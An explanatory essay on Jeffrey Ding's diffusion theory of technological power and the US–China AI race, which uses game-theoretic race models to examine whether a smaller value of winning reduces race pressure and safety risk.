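# Technology diffusion, the AI race and the cost of safety restraint

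## What the diffusion view says and what an AI race is

The diffusion view, a position in the study of international politics, holds that a country gains power from a major technology mainly by using it widely, and less by inventing it or having the best version first. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, stated the view most fully in the book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) and a related article in *International Studies Quarterly*. His evidence comes from past industrial revolutions, but he wrote with artificial intelligence in mind. Many American and Chinese officials believe their countries are in an AI race. If the view holds for AI, building the most capable model first brings less power than those officials suppose, and a country that slows down for safety gives up less.

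### Two theories of technology and power

Ding's theory applies to general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. In *Engines of Power* (2021), a paper on how these technologies affect military power, Ding and Allan Dafoe note that economists and economic historians largely agree on three features of such a technology. It keeps improving, it comes to be used in most sectors, and it brings its full benefits only when the sectors that adopt it make their own inventions. For example, factory owners who replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old shafts and belts gained little. The gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and redesigned the factory's layout.

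Many important technologies are not general-purpose. The electric car has one use, transport, as Ding pointed out in an interview for *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), published by the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research institute. Advances in cars also do little for AI, although advances in AI will change the car industry. The case for counting AI as general-purpose rests partly on patents. Machine-learning patents are cited across a wider range of technology classes than biotechnology patents are, but this is only an early sign. Twenty-odd years ago many people expected nanotechnology to transform everything, and Ding advises humility about spotting the next general-purpose technology.

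Speaking to The Wire China, a magazine on China's economy, Ding divided technological change into phases. Invention is the first breakthrough, innovation is its first practical application, and diffusion, or adoption, is the technology's spread through a country's firms, households and public bodies. He grants that innovation may matter most for a new drug, but he thinks diffusion always matters most for a general-purpose technology. He complains that writers on technology and world politics tend to stop at innovation.

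Ding argues against leading-sector theory, which holds that the country that dominates a new industry sells to the whole world, earns monopoly profits until others catch up, and reinvests them at home. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and semiconductors, and American policymakers who thought this way feared that it would become the world's foremost economy, as Wellisz recalled in *Tomorrow's Electricity* (2024), a review of Ding's book. Japanese productivity did climb from about 30 percent of the American level to within 5 percent of it. But Japanese firms outside the leading industries were much slower than American ones to adopt computers, and Japan never overtook the United States.

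In the leading-sector theory, the gains come early, while the pioneer still has its industry to itself, whereas Ding expects them late. He told Stanford HAI in *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022) that Britain had a cheap process for making wrought iron in the late 1700s, but that the real effect on growth came only from about 1815, after the process had spurred precision machining and iron machinery had spread. In the same interview he suggested that AI might take about four decades to show up in national productivity. Some dispute such a slow timetable because AI systems now help build their own successors, an objection Ding calls reasonable.

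Leading-sector theorists also watch the new industry and its exports, while diffusion theorists watch the industries that use the technology. By the first measure, wrought iron would have looked unimportant, since iron goods were not a large share of British exports and earned no great monopoly profits. Its value came from the machines that buyers made with it. So the revenues of the companies that build AI models are a poor guide to how much a country gains from AI, and how well its hospitals and logistics firms use the models is a better one.

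The most important practical disagreement is about institutions. A government that believes in leading sectors will spend heavily on research and development, recruit star scientists and count patents. One that believes in diffusion will train large numbers of competent engineers and tie universities closely to industry. It will also care about common technical standards, which let one sector's methods work in another. Ding writes in his book that "ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors" matter most. For AI, he deliberately set a low bar and counted universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference in 2020 or 2021. He found 159 in the United States and 29 in China. Those figures predate the spread of chatbots, so they are better evidence of what Ding thinks is worth measuring than of where the two countries stand now.

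American manufacturing between 1870 and 1914 is perhaps his clearest case. Britain, France and Germany were ahead in science and built very sophisticated machine tools, which cut and shape metal precisely. American firms adopted such tools far more widely and used them to make goods from standard, interchangeable parts, from sewing machines to bicycles. The Morrill Act had created land-grant universities to teach the mechanical arts, and within a few decades the number of American universities grew from fewer than 20 to more than a hundred. Britain trained too few mechanical engineers, while Germany trained plenty but taught them theory at a distance from the factories. The United States replaced Britain as the economic leader without having led in science.

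Three industrial revolutions are a small sample, but Ding adds statistical analysis to his case studies, according to a summary of the book by the University of Oxford, where he took his doctorate. He reports that research spending and patents predict long-run productivity growth less well than measures of diffusion do. He claims less than some of his readers do. He told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that the book does not fully explain why Britain became a great power. It asks how technology, if it was the driving force, made Britain the leader in productivity. He also calls research "still important". A country has to be somewhere near the leading edge to have technology worth spreading.

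### Three contests under one name

"The AI race" usually means the competition between the United States and China to lead in AI. Much of the language comes from the Cold War. When the Chinese startup DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the US Senate, told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957. Ding replies that although the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, the United States built the industries that used satellites. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, celebrated R1 as proof that China had moved ahead.

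Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, compared how officials and internet users in the United States and China talked about DeepSeek. They conclude that "who is winning?" is the wrong question. They argue that politicians use talk of a race to justify spending and export restrictions, then point to those measures as proof that a race is on. This is a good reason not to take the word "race" at face value, but it doesn't show that the competition is imaginary. American and Chinese companies and governments do compete, over several things at once.

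Analysts count different numbers of AI races. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, list five. Martin Chorzempa, an economist who studies China, counts three in the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026): frontier capabilities, diffusion at home and diffusion abroad. The distinctions that matter for what racing is worth are between building the best model, using AI most widely and gaining a military advantage.

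Building the best model is a contest over the frontier, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time. A country's frontier lead is how far its best models are ahead of a rival's, measured in months or benchmark points. Many people in this contest are aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches capable humans across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony given to a US House committee in April, put the best Chinese models several months or more behind the American ones. Four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese investors in AI, planned to spend a little over $53 billion over three years. Chan told the committee that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if computing power and AGI were all that counted.

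Chan also said that Chinese policymakers are mostly in a different race, to put AI to work. Their "AI Plus" programme aims to bring it into manufacturing, health care, education and government services. This is the adoption race, the competition between countries to put AI to use fastest across their economies and governments. Countries also compete to have their AI used abroad. Chinese companies let anyone download and adapt many of their best models for free, and downloads of Chinese models have overtaken those of American ones on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. David Sacks, as the White House's AI czar, defined winning as 80 percent of the world using American technology.

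Who leads in adoption is harder to settle than who has the best model. Kahl and Mitre note that China installs more industrial robots than any other country. Ding argued in 2024 that China had a "diffusion deficit" because its firms were far behind American ones in adopting cloud computing and industrial software. Chorzempa thinks China may not be as far ahead in AI adoption as many people assume. The disagreement is partly about what to count, since robots on assembly lines and mobile payments favour China and business software favours the United States.

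In the military contest, countries try to use AI to gain an advantage in war and intelligence, for example by processing intelligence faster, speeding up commanders' decisions or fielding autonomous weapons. Having the best model at home does not guarantee that advantage. Kahl and Mitre complain that American security agencies lack early access to the newest models and buy technology slowly, and they say China has a structural advantage because its government requires civilian and military technology to be combined. Ding's book is about economic leadership, so it bears on this contest only indirectly. A government could accept all of Ding's claims about productivity and still worry about a rival with a better tool for breaking into computer networks.

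The diffusion view is that the race to adopt AI matters much more for economic power than the race to build the best model. It largely leaves open how the military race ranks against these two.

### Safety restraint and race pressure

Safety restraint means accepting delay or cost to make AI safer, for example by testing a model longer, releasing it later or limiting the speed of development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposes slowing the rate at which models improve. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, which is to give these evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The limits on speed come in later steps, which depend on other companies and eventually on other governments,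 including China's.

Amodei wants others to slow down too because of race pressure, the incentive to move faster and accept more risk because a rival might get ahead. Anthropic's own revision of its safety policy in February 2026 is an example. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) quotes the new wording, under which the company will delay risky development "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The commitment to delay therefore lapses once a competitor draws close. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies, describes intense pressure on each company and each country not to slow down alone.

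That pressure depends on how much the racers think is at stake. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* summarises a formal model of companies racing towards AGI. The model's first assumption is that the companies believe being first is enormously valuable. Without that belief, they would have little reason to move resources from safety to speed.

Governments hold beliefs of the same sort. Georgetown Law's *Diffuse and Democratize* contrasts people who see AI as a new Manhattan Project, in which whoever reaches the frontier first gains an overwhelming advantage, with people who expect gradual progress and slow diffusion, and notes that the two groups adopt radically different strategies. If Ding's economic history is right, governments have overestimated the value of winning, meaning how much better off a country is if it gets there before its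 rival. He told EIG that managing accidents with powerful AI systems may take more cooperation between the two countries, and that a mistaken picture of the competition gets in the way. But if a frontier lead could grow into lasting dominance over every rival, governments would have good reason to fear coming second, and the history of machine tools would be a poor reason to slow down.

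## The argument that diffusion makes racing less worthwhile

Ding's economic history contains no argument about safety. Getting from American machine tools to the conclusion that a country can afford to be careful with AI takes six premises:

1. A country's long-run power rests mainly on productivity across its whole economy.
2. With a general-purpose technology, that productivity comes from wide adoption, which is slow.
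3. AI is a general-purpose technology.
4. Being first at the frontier adds little to a country's adoption.
5. Race pressure rises with the perceived value of winning.
6. Safety restraint slows the frontier more than it slows adoption.

Premises 1 to 4 together imply that a frontier lead is worth less than most officials assume. If premise 5 also holds, race pressure should ease, and if premise 6 holds, those who hold back for safety should lose less by doing so.

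### Support for the premises

The economic part of the argument comes from Ding, who said in *Inside China's AI Strategy*, an April 2025 episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast, that he would choose productivity if he could use only one variable to explain a country's long-term power. He argued that great powers became economic leaders first and later turned that into military and diplomatic influence, as the United States did in the two world wars. He also cited the political scientist Michael Beckley, who found that total GDP overstates the power of populous but inefficient countries. These claims concern power over decades, and a country on course to become the more productive one could still lose a war before it got there.

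His favourite example of slow adoption is electricity. In an interview with the South China Morning Post, *China vs. USA* (2026), he said that the Soviet Union was a leading innovator in electricity, but that by 1970 the United States had spread it most widely. American productivity gains came four decades after the first dynamo because they depended on complementary inventions such as the steam turbine. He also cites OECD research finding that new technologies now reach the leading firms of a second country sooner than they used to, but take longer to spread from those firms to everyone else. If AI follows the same pattern, a rival's best firms will copy it quickly, but it will spread slowly within a country.

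Ding is cautious about premise 3 and calls AI only "potentially" the next general-purpose technology. But the argument depends mostly on premise 4, that being first adds little to adoption. One reason given for this premise is that rivals usually get the idea too. Several countries built the first industrial generators at about the same time. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) gives a recent example. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and said little about its methods. But the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, admit that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades. They think AI is different because it depends less on industrial capacity and unwritten manufacturing knowledge.

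The leader also has to put its model to work. A speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that spreading a frontier model across an economy takes data centres and electricity, and that every company has to settle questions such as who is liable when something goes wrong with customers' data.

### Two countries, as an illustration

Suppose Country A has better models than Country B, and firms producing 10% of A's output use them. The models raise those firms' output by 30%, so national output rises by 3% (0.10 × 0.30). Country B's models raise users' output by only 15%, but firms producing 40% of its output use them, so national output rises by 6% (0.40 × 0.15). If adoption in A stays at 10%, its models would have to raise users' output by 60% to match B's gain.

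These numbers are made up, and the formula doesn't favour adoption. It multiplies the share of the economy using AI by the gain per user, so doubling either one doubles the national gain. A could equally catch up by keeping its current models and getting 20% of its economy to use them. The diffusion view adds the empirical claim that countries differ a lot in how widely they use a technology, but only a little, and not for long, in how good their best version is.

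B's models will improve too. Once they are as good as A's current ones, B's gain per user rises to 30% and its output is up 12%, so A now needs a gain of 120% to match B. In general, A needs four times B's gain per user for as long as B has four times the adoption. Suppose B copies A's models with a delay of six months, and the gain per user doubles every year. Then A's gain is always about 1.4 times B's, far short of the four times it needs. For a six-month lead to make up for the difference in adoption, the gain would have to double every three months.

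A tool that helps an accountant write reports faster probably wouldn't do that. AI that did whole jobs by itself might, since a firm could then grow by running more copies instead of hiring. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their own successors, might keep the gains doubling. Or A's adopters might be concentrated in work that everyone else depends on, such as research or chip design, so that 10% of the economy raised productivity in the other 90%. Better models might also be easier to adopt, in which case A's lead in quality would become a lead in adoption, and premise 4 would be false.

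Ding has a reply to part of this. When the podcast's host asked him about AI companies' vision of a "country of geniuses in a data center", he answered that Britain had no monopoly on geniuses in the first industrial revolution, since France produced major inventions too. Britain's advantage was that ordinary people had learned applied mechanics, some at night classes, and could put iron machinery to use across many industries. In his view, the AI companies' account covers only how the geniuses come up with ideas, while his covers how those ideas are then put to use. This is a good reply if people have to apply the AI's ideas, but a much weaker one if the AI can apply them itself.

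Arbel and Tokson answer the point about self-improvement differently. They say it would give a lasting lead only if its returns were exponential, because otherwise a competitor would catch up soon after its own systems began improving themselves. They expect diminishing returns, with hardware and electricity as the ultimate limits.

### Three conclusions that are easy to confuse

Someone who accepts the argument might conclude that states gain less by racing, that they lose less by exercising restraint, or that they will race less, but these are separate claims.

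Premises 1 to 4 imply that racing yields less. This is a claim about what a frontier lead is worth, and it could be true even if no government believed it.

The claim that restraint costs less also depends on premise 6, and here the diffusion view can become an argument against safety measures. If a country's power comes from adoption, any restraint that slows adoption is expensive. Suppose Country A tests its models for longer, so its gain per user is 27% instead of 30%. That costs it 0.3% of output. If the same rules also cut its adopters from 10% of the economy to 8%, the total cost is more than 0.8%. Firms can keep using the models they already have when the frontier slows, whereas strict rules on hospitals or banks directly restrict adopters. So premise 6 is plausible for some kinds of restraint and doubtful for others, and even a slower frontier may cost more the longer it lasts.

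Some writers go further and say that safety speeds up adoption. In *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, Klaassen and McDonald (2026) argue that people won't willingly adopt technology they distrust. They cite a 2025 survey in which 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, against 32% in the United States. Their remedy includes rigorous outside evaluation of AI systems. But they attribute the Chinese figure mostly to decades in which new technology visibly improved daily life, so the survey is weak evidence that testing would raise trust in America.

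Jackson (2026) makes a better argument in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. He says that what matters is a country's benefit from AI minus its losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that reaches advanced AI after its rivals could therefore pull ahead later if it manages the risks better. His scenarios are hypothetical. He also focuses more on deployment than on development, so his paper supports careful adoption more than it supports slowing frontier development.

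Amodei would have American companies slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. He fears that if they slowed any more, China could pull ahead and dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. If the diffusion view is right about national power, this limit is too strict, because a country could fall a few months behind without losing much. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't just stop, but asks how a small advantage in frontier models would turn into military domination, since drones also require minerals, factories, trained engineers and supply lines. That is a fair question, but an argument about long-run productivity can't settle it, as Ding (2023) acknowledged in testimony to the Senate intelligence committee.

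A government could reject Ding's whole argument and still think that restraint would sacrifice little. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from the opposite assumption, that the race matters enormously for believers in superintelligence, but argues that safety rules would change the outcome so little that even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

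The conclusion that states will race less is the hardest to reach. Premise 5 concerns the *perceived* value of winning, so officials would have to believe premises 1 to 4 as well. They would also have to be racing for economic power, and not mainly for military advantage or prestige. Many officials don't believe the premises yet. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin complains that "everybody thinks" China will win if America slows down, a belief he rejects.

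Even officials persuaded by this argument might race at something else. Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, recommends that Washington act on the view that AI will spread sector by sector, but he still wants the United States to compete by building smaller data centres near users, expanding the grid and recruiting talent. He also wants it to stay ready to sprint if AGI starts to look close. Klaassen and McDonald also want the West to win, but at deployment.

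Arbel and Tokson come closest to drawing all three conclusions. They argue that the benefits of winning are small and temporary, and that the pressure to race damages safety. They also argue that once policymakers drop the idea of a finish line, cooperation on safety standards, international agreements on military AI and "measured pacing of frontier development" become possible. They do not go as far as predicting that governments will choose these measures. Their argument depends more on how fast AI knowledge leaks than on productivity, so it could hold even if Ding's economic history turned out to be a bad guide to AI.

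The six premises leave out companies. Premises 1 to 4 concern what a country gains, but a company depends on revenue, and having the best model for a few months may be worth a great deal to it even if the country gains little. Arbel and Tokson note that the leading labs change places on the leaderboards every month, and take this as a warning against overinvesting in a lead. These changes could just as well be a sign that companies are racing very hard. Arbel and Tokson expect ordinary competition to continue without the talk of a national race, but think that developers would then take the time to test their systems, if only to avoid liability.

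The argument also leaves out how large the safety risks are. It implies that restraint sacrifices less, but whether restraint is worthwhile also depends on what it prevents. Even a small sacrifice would be a waste if the risks were trivial. But if building superintelligence before anyone can control it would be, as Arbel and Tokson put it, "a race toward a brick wall", then slowing down makes sense however much power a frontier lead would bring.

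### How far Ding goes

Ding holds that racing to AGI yields less than its supporters think. *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), which he wrote for the American think tank RAND, argues that the United States is preparing for the wrong race. National security officials imagine a sprint that one country will win within a few years by introducing AGI. Ding expects a "diffusion marathon" that lasts for decades and, as he told the South China Morning Post, has no obvious finish line. He still sees this as a race, and most of the paper sets out a national strategy for it. In June 2026 he told the Swiss bank UBS that the United States had "a much larger margin to fail" than China, because he still sees a diffusion deficit in China.

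He is less sure about AI itself. He told the Future of Life Institute that he is no technical expert and reasons from past industrial revolutions, while people inside the AI companies can see things that he can't. He expected AI to develop as many specialised services, each for a narrow task, and so to be spread among companies and countries. When the host objected that ChatGPT already did many different tasks, he called this a good counterpoint. He said he might be wrong about the whole path, so people should take safety measures that make sense on any path, or prepare for the worst case.

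By May 2026 his tone was sharper. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter, attacks a paper in which Anthropic argued that the next two years or so would decide the contest with China. Ding thinks AI's effects on national power may be ten years away or more. He cites an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any of the code by hand. For a time the team spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output, and it had to reorganise its work around directing and monitoring AI agents. If three engineers had to change that much, he argues, an entire economy or army will need a long time. One reader who admired his book replied that he had been too quick to dismiss the possibility of massive improvement on a short timeline. That seems right, since he gives recursive self-improvement only a one-sentence concession, and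 his example concerns how organisations adapt to AI, not how fast AI improves.

Ding told the podcast that, over a long enough period, prudent regulation need not conflict with an advantage in diffusion. This is more a hypothesis than a finding, and he suggested that someone study steamboat explosions and the early fear of electricity. In his UBS interview, he gave the example of nuclear power. Safety concerns held back its adoption, and he thinks more prudent regulation in certain countries might have led to wider use. One conspicuous AI failure could likewise set adoption back by years. He did not call for slower development at the frontier in either interview.

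He does favour working with China on safety. In an interview with Wang (2025), *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, he said that during the Cold War it was in America's interest for its fiercest rivals to have good nuclear safety technology. He wants American and Chinese scientists to build up contacts now, so that a channel exists if very powerful AI appears. He also doubts the common claim that a large American lead would make AI safer by giving the country time to be careful. His newsletter cites a formal model by Armstrong and colleagues in which, when each team knows only its own progress, extra competitors increase the danger at low levels of capability but can reduce it at high ones.

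## How the value of winning affects safety in race models

The fifth premise of the argument is that race pressure rises with the perceived value of winning. Researchers can examine this premise with race models from game theory. A race model lists what each competitor would gain or lose in every outcome, and researchers use it to work out what each would do if it cared only about its own result. They can use these models to study how safety would change with the value of winning, but not to measure how valuable winning at AI really is.

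### When racing is a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose countries A and B must each choose between racing to AGI and holding back for safety. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the payoffs they think supporters of racing assume. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. B faces the same payoffs, so each does better by racing whatever the other does, and they end up with 2 each when they could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The result depends only on the order of the payoffs, not their exact size.

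Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then change two of the payoffs. They argue that a race leaves less time for safety research and raises the risk of nuclear war, so they lower the payoff when both countries race from 2 to 1. This makes the race worse for both countries but doesn't change what either does, because 1 is still better than 0. They also doubt that being first would bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, because a rival could steal the winning model or sabotage the data centre. They therefore lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

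That is only barely true. At these numbers, a country gets 3 from either choice if its rival holds back, but if the rival races, it gets 1 from racing and 0 from holding back. It would therefore race if it saw any chance of its rival racing. If the payoff for racing alone fell below 3, each country would prefer to hold back as long as it expected the other to do the same. But each would still race if it expected the other to race, so the outcome would depend on trust.

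A smaller prize should also help safety in a way their tables omit. If winning brings less, a developer loses less by coming second, so the payoff for holding back alone should rise from 0. Once that payoff exceeds 1, holding back is the better choice even against a rival that races.

Shared danger has a less direct effect. If B races, much of the danger reaches A whether A races or not, and that part lowers both of A's payoffs equally. Only the extra danger that A adds by joining in can change its choice. If this is great enough to make racing together worse than coming second, while the prize stays large, the game becomes chicken, in which each country would give way if it had to but hopes the other will do so first. Two comparisons therefore settle which game the countries are in:

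| | Racing alone beats joint restraint | Joint restraint beats racing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Racing together beats holding back alone | Prisoner's dilemma: both race | Trust game: both race or both hold back |
| Holding back alone beats racing together | Chicken: one races, the other gives way | Both hold back |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, partly because a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

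*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed numbers with variables. Two states decide whether to pause work on superintelligence. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A state that races improves its odds of winning, but if it wins it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, a figure based loosely on expert surveys. If that happens, both states lose C.

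For two evenly matched states in a fairly predictable race where the winner takes everything (W = 1), their formulas predict that both race if the cost of losing control, C, is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they pause only if they trust each other, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. Halving the winner's advantage lowers these thresholds to 0.3 and 3.9. At C = 1, losing control is as much worse than losing safely as losing safely is worse than winning when W = 1. If both states put C at 1, they are certain to race when W = 1, but with the winner's advantage halved they pause if they trust each other.

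### Choosing how much safety to give up

Countries and companies also choose how carefully to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which Ding's newsletter cites, models a race in which each team picks its own level of care.

Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and an upper limit, then picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. A team that is 0.2 behind the leader in capability can therefore draw level by choosing a safety level 0.2 lower. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The losers' safety levels don't affect these probabilities.

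A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity". At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity here is the difference between a team's payoff from winning and its payoff when a rival wins, so *e* measures the value of winning and doesn't imply hatred.

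How much safety will the leader choose if everybody knows everybody's capability? Say the leader is ahead of the next team by *D* and picks safety level *s*. To overtake it, the follower must choose a safety level just below *s* − *D*. Its AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − *D*, so that is its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking therefore doesn't pay as long as

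*s* − *D* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without being overtaken, so it sets *s* to *D*/*e*, or to 1 if *D*/*e* is greater than 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − *s*.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. The follower would have to lower its safety to 0.3 to win, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.3. Letting the leader win gives it 0.5 × 0.6, which is also 0.3, so it has no reason to try.

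| Lead *D* | Enmity *e* | Leader's safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.125 | 87.5% |

The percentages follow from the formula and are not forecasts, but their pattern supports premise 5. With the lead fixed at 0.2, lowering the value of winning reduces the risk from 80% to zero. The last row shows how much the lead matters too. The leader in this model uses its lead to improve safety, which is roughly what Amodei wants American companies to do. The model also supports the claim, which Ding doubts, that a bigger lead gives a country time to be careful.

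Armstrong and colleagues also average over all the leads that chance might produce, and compare what happens when teams know more or less about one another. With two teams and capabilities between 0 and 1, their formulas give these risks:

| What each team knows | Risk at *e* = 1 | Risk at *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
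| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% |

Halving the value of winning lowers the risk in every row. It lowers it least when teams know only their own capability, because a weak team then has to cut corners without knowing whether its rival is weak too. More competitors usually raise the risk. With full knowledge, an enmity of 1 and five teams instead of two, it is 83%.

### Copying shrinks the prize and the lead together

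Arbel and Tokson thought the prize was small mainly because rivals copy a breakthrough within months. Copying has two opposing effects in the formula for the leader's safety level. It lowers *e*, because the loser soon has much the same technology as the winner, but it also lowers *D*, because followers stay close behind.

The risk depends on the ratio of the lead to enmity, so a smaller prize makes the race safer only if enmity shrinks by a larger proportion than the lead does. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the risk is 80%. If faster copying cuts enmity to 0.4 and the lead to 0.05, the risk rises to 87.5%, although winning is worth less than half of what it was. Enmity would have to fall to 0.25 to keep the risk at 80%, and to 0.05 to eliminate it.

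So it matters why the prize is small. Leads narrow if it is small because knowledge leaks, as Arbel and Tokson argue, but not if it is small because adoption matters more, as Ding argues. The two arguments could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about safety.

The timing of the copying also matters. If rivals could copy only the finished AI, after the race was over, copying would lower *e* and leave *D*, which measures how much safety the follower would have to give up to close the gap, unchanged. But AI companies release a new model every few months, and a rival that copies one starts closer to the leader in the race for the next, so copying lowers *D* too. Nobody knows how large China's lag of several months is in units of *D*.

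### Close races with an uncertain result

Narrow leads are dangerous in this model partly because it makes the strong assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. When two teams are exactly level, even the smallest cut in safety decides the race, so each undercuts the other until both have cut safety to zero. This happens at any enmity above zero, and a smaller prize does not prevent it.

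*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes the assumption that the higher score always wins. In its model, two states are developing a dangerous military technology, and a higher score only improves a state's odds, by an amount that depends on the race's "decisiveness", *m*. A state that scores 0.1 higher than its rival wins 62% of the time at *m* = 5 and 73% of the time at *m* = 10. As *m* grows without limit, the higher score always wins and the result is Armstrong's formula again.

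If two states are level and both choose safety level *s*, either one can raise its chance of winning by *mx*/4 by cutting its safety by a tiny amount *x*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely by *x* in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The cut stops being worthwhile when *mse*/4 = 1/2, so both states settle on *s* = 2/(*me*), or on *s* = 1 if 2/(*me*) is greater than 1.

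At *m* = 10, lowering enmity from 0.9 to 0.4 reduces the risk of disaster in a tied race from 78% to 50%. At *m* = 5, it reduces the risk from 56% to zero. A smaller prize can therefore make a race safer even when nobody has a lead, provided that cutting corners doesn't reliably win. This considerably weakens the worry about narrow leads, though the worry would return if the race became more decisive.

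Emery-Xu and colleagues think this happened with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. Spending then rose steeply, and the project went ahead with its first test even though one of its physicists, Edward Teller, had feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. But the United States also entered the war in those years, which raised the value of beating Germany. In a model where narrower estimates and a higher value of winning both reduce safety, the example can't show which one was responsible.

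They also qualify Armstrong's finding that information is dangerous. Knowing that a rival is close makes a state cut corners, but knowing that the rival is far ahead can make the state give up. In their model, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had four. Better information might have spared both countries some of the arms race.

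For premise 5, their most useful point is that enmity can be high for two reasons: the states may already be bitter rivals, or the technology may bring a very large gain to whoever gets it. They presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the bomb if its competitor had been Britain. Even bitter rivals wouldn't cut many corners on safety for a slightly better fighter jet. In all their scenarios, higher enmity leaves safety the same or lower. The diffusion view, however, concerns only the size of the gain, so an American official who accepted it might still hate the thought of coming second to China.

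Copying has another drawback in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues. Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's precautions, but a country that comes second may also build a dangerous system. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety affect the risk too, each state benefits less from its own care and takes less of it. In the version where no state knows its capability, if the loser's safety counts as much as the winner's and enmity is 0.9, the states choose little more than half the safety level they otherwise would. If AI knowledge leaks quickly, many countries will run powerful systems and this case will be more realistic.

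### Races that unfold over time

All these models have a single round. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a draft on international races, two states learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait or deploy the version it has. A more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. Waiting makes a given version safer but gives the rival another chance to deploy.

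In this model, narrowing the lead can raise or lower the risk. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology until it catches up, so catching up raises the risk. If the states are very hostile and the laggard is not so far behind, it gambles on an unsafe version because it can't expect to win otherwise. Catching up then lowers the risk, because the laggard can compete without gambling. Greater hostility never makes the race safer.

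Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology somewhat safer can raise total risk, because states then deploy powerful versions they would otherwise have avoided. Reducing the value of winning does not have this effect.

The laggard also gambles in Roussel and colleagues' model. Suppose one state has a clear lead (0.2 on their scale, enough to win 88% of the time if both make the same choice), the winner takes everything and the cost of losing control is 2. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the laggard races to overtake it. If the winner's advantage is halved, both pause. So a smaller prize can discourage racing by a desperate laggard as well as by an anxious leader.

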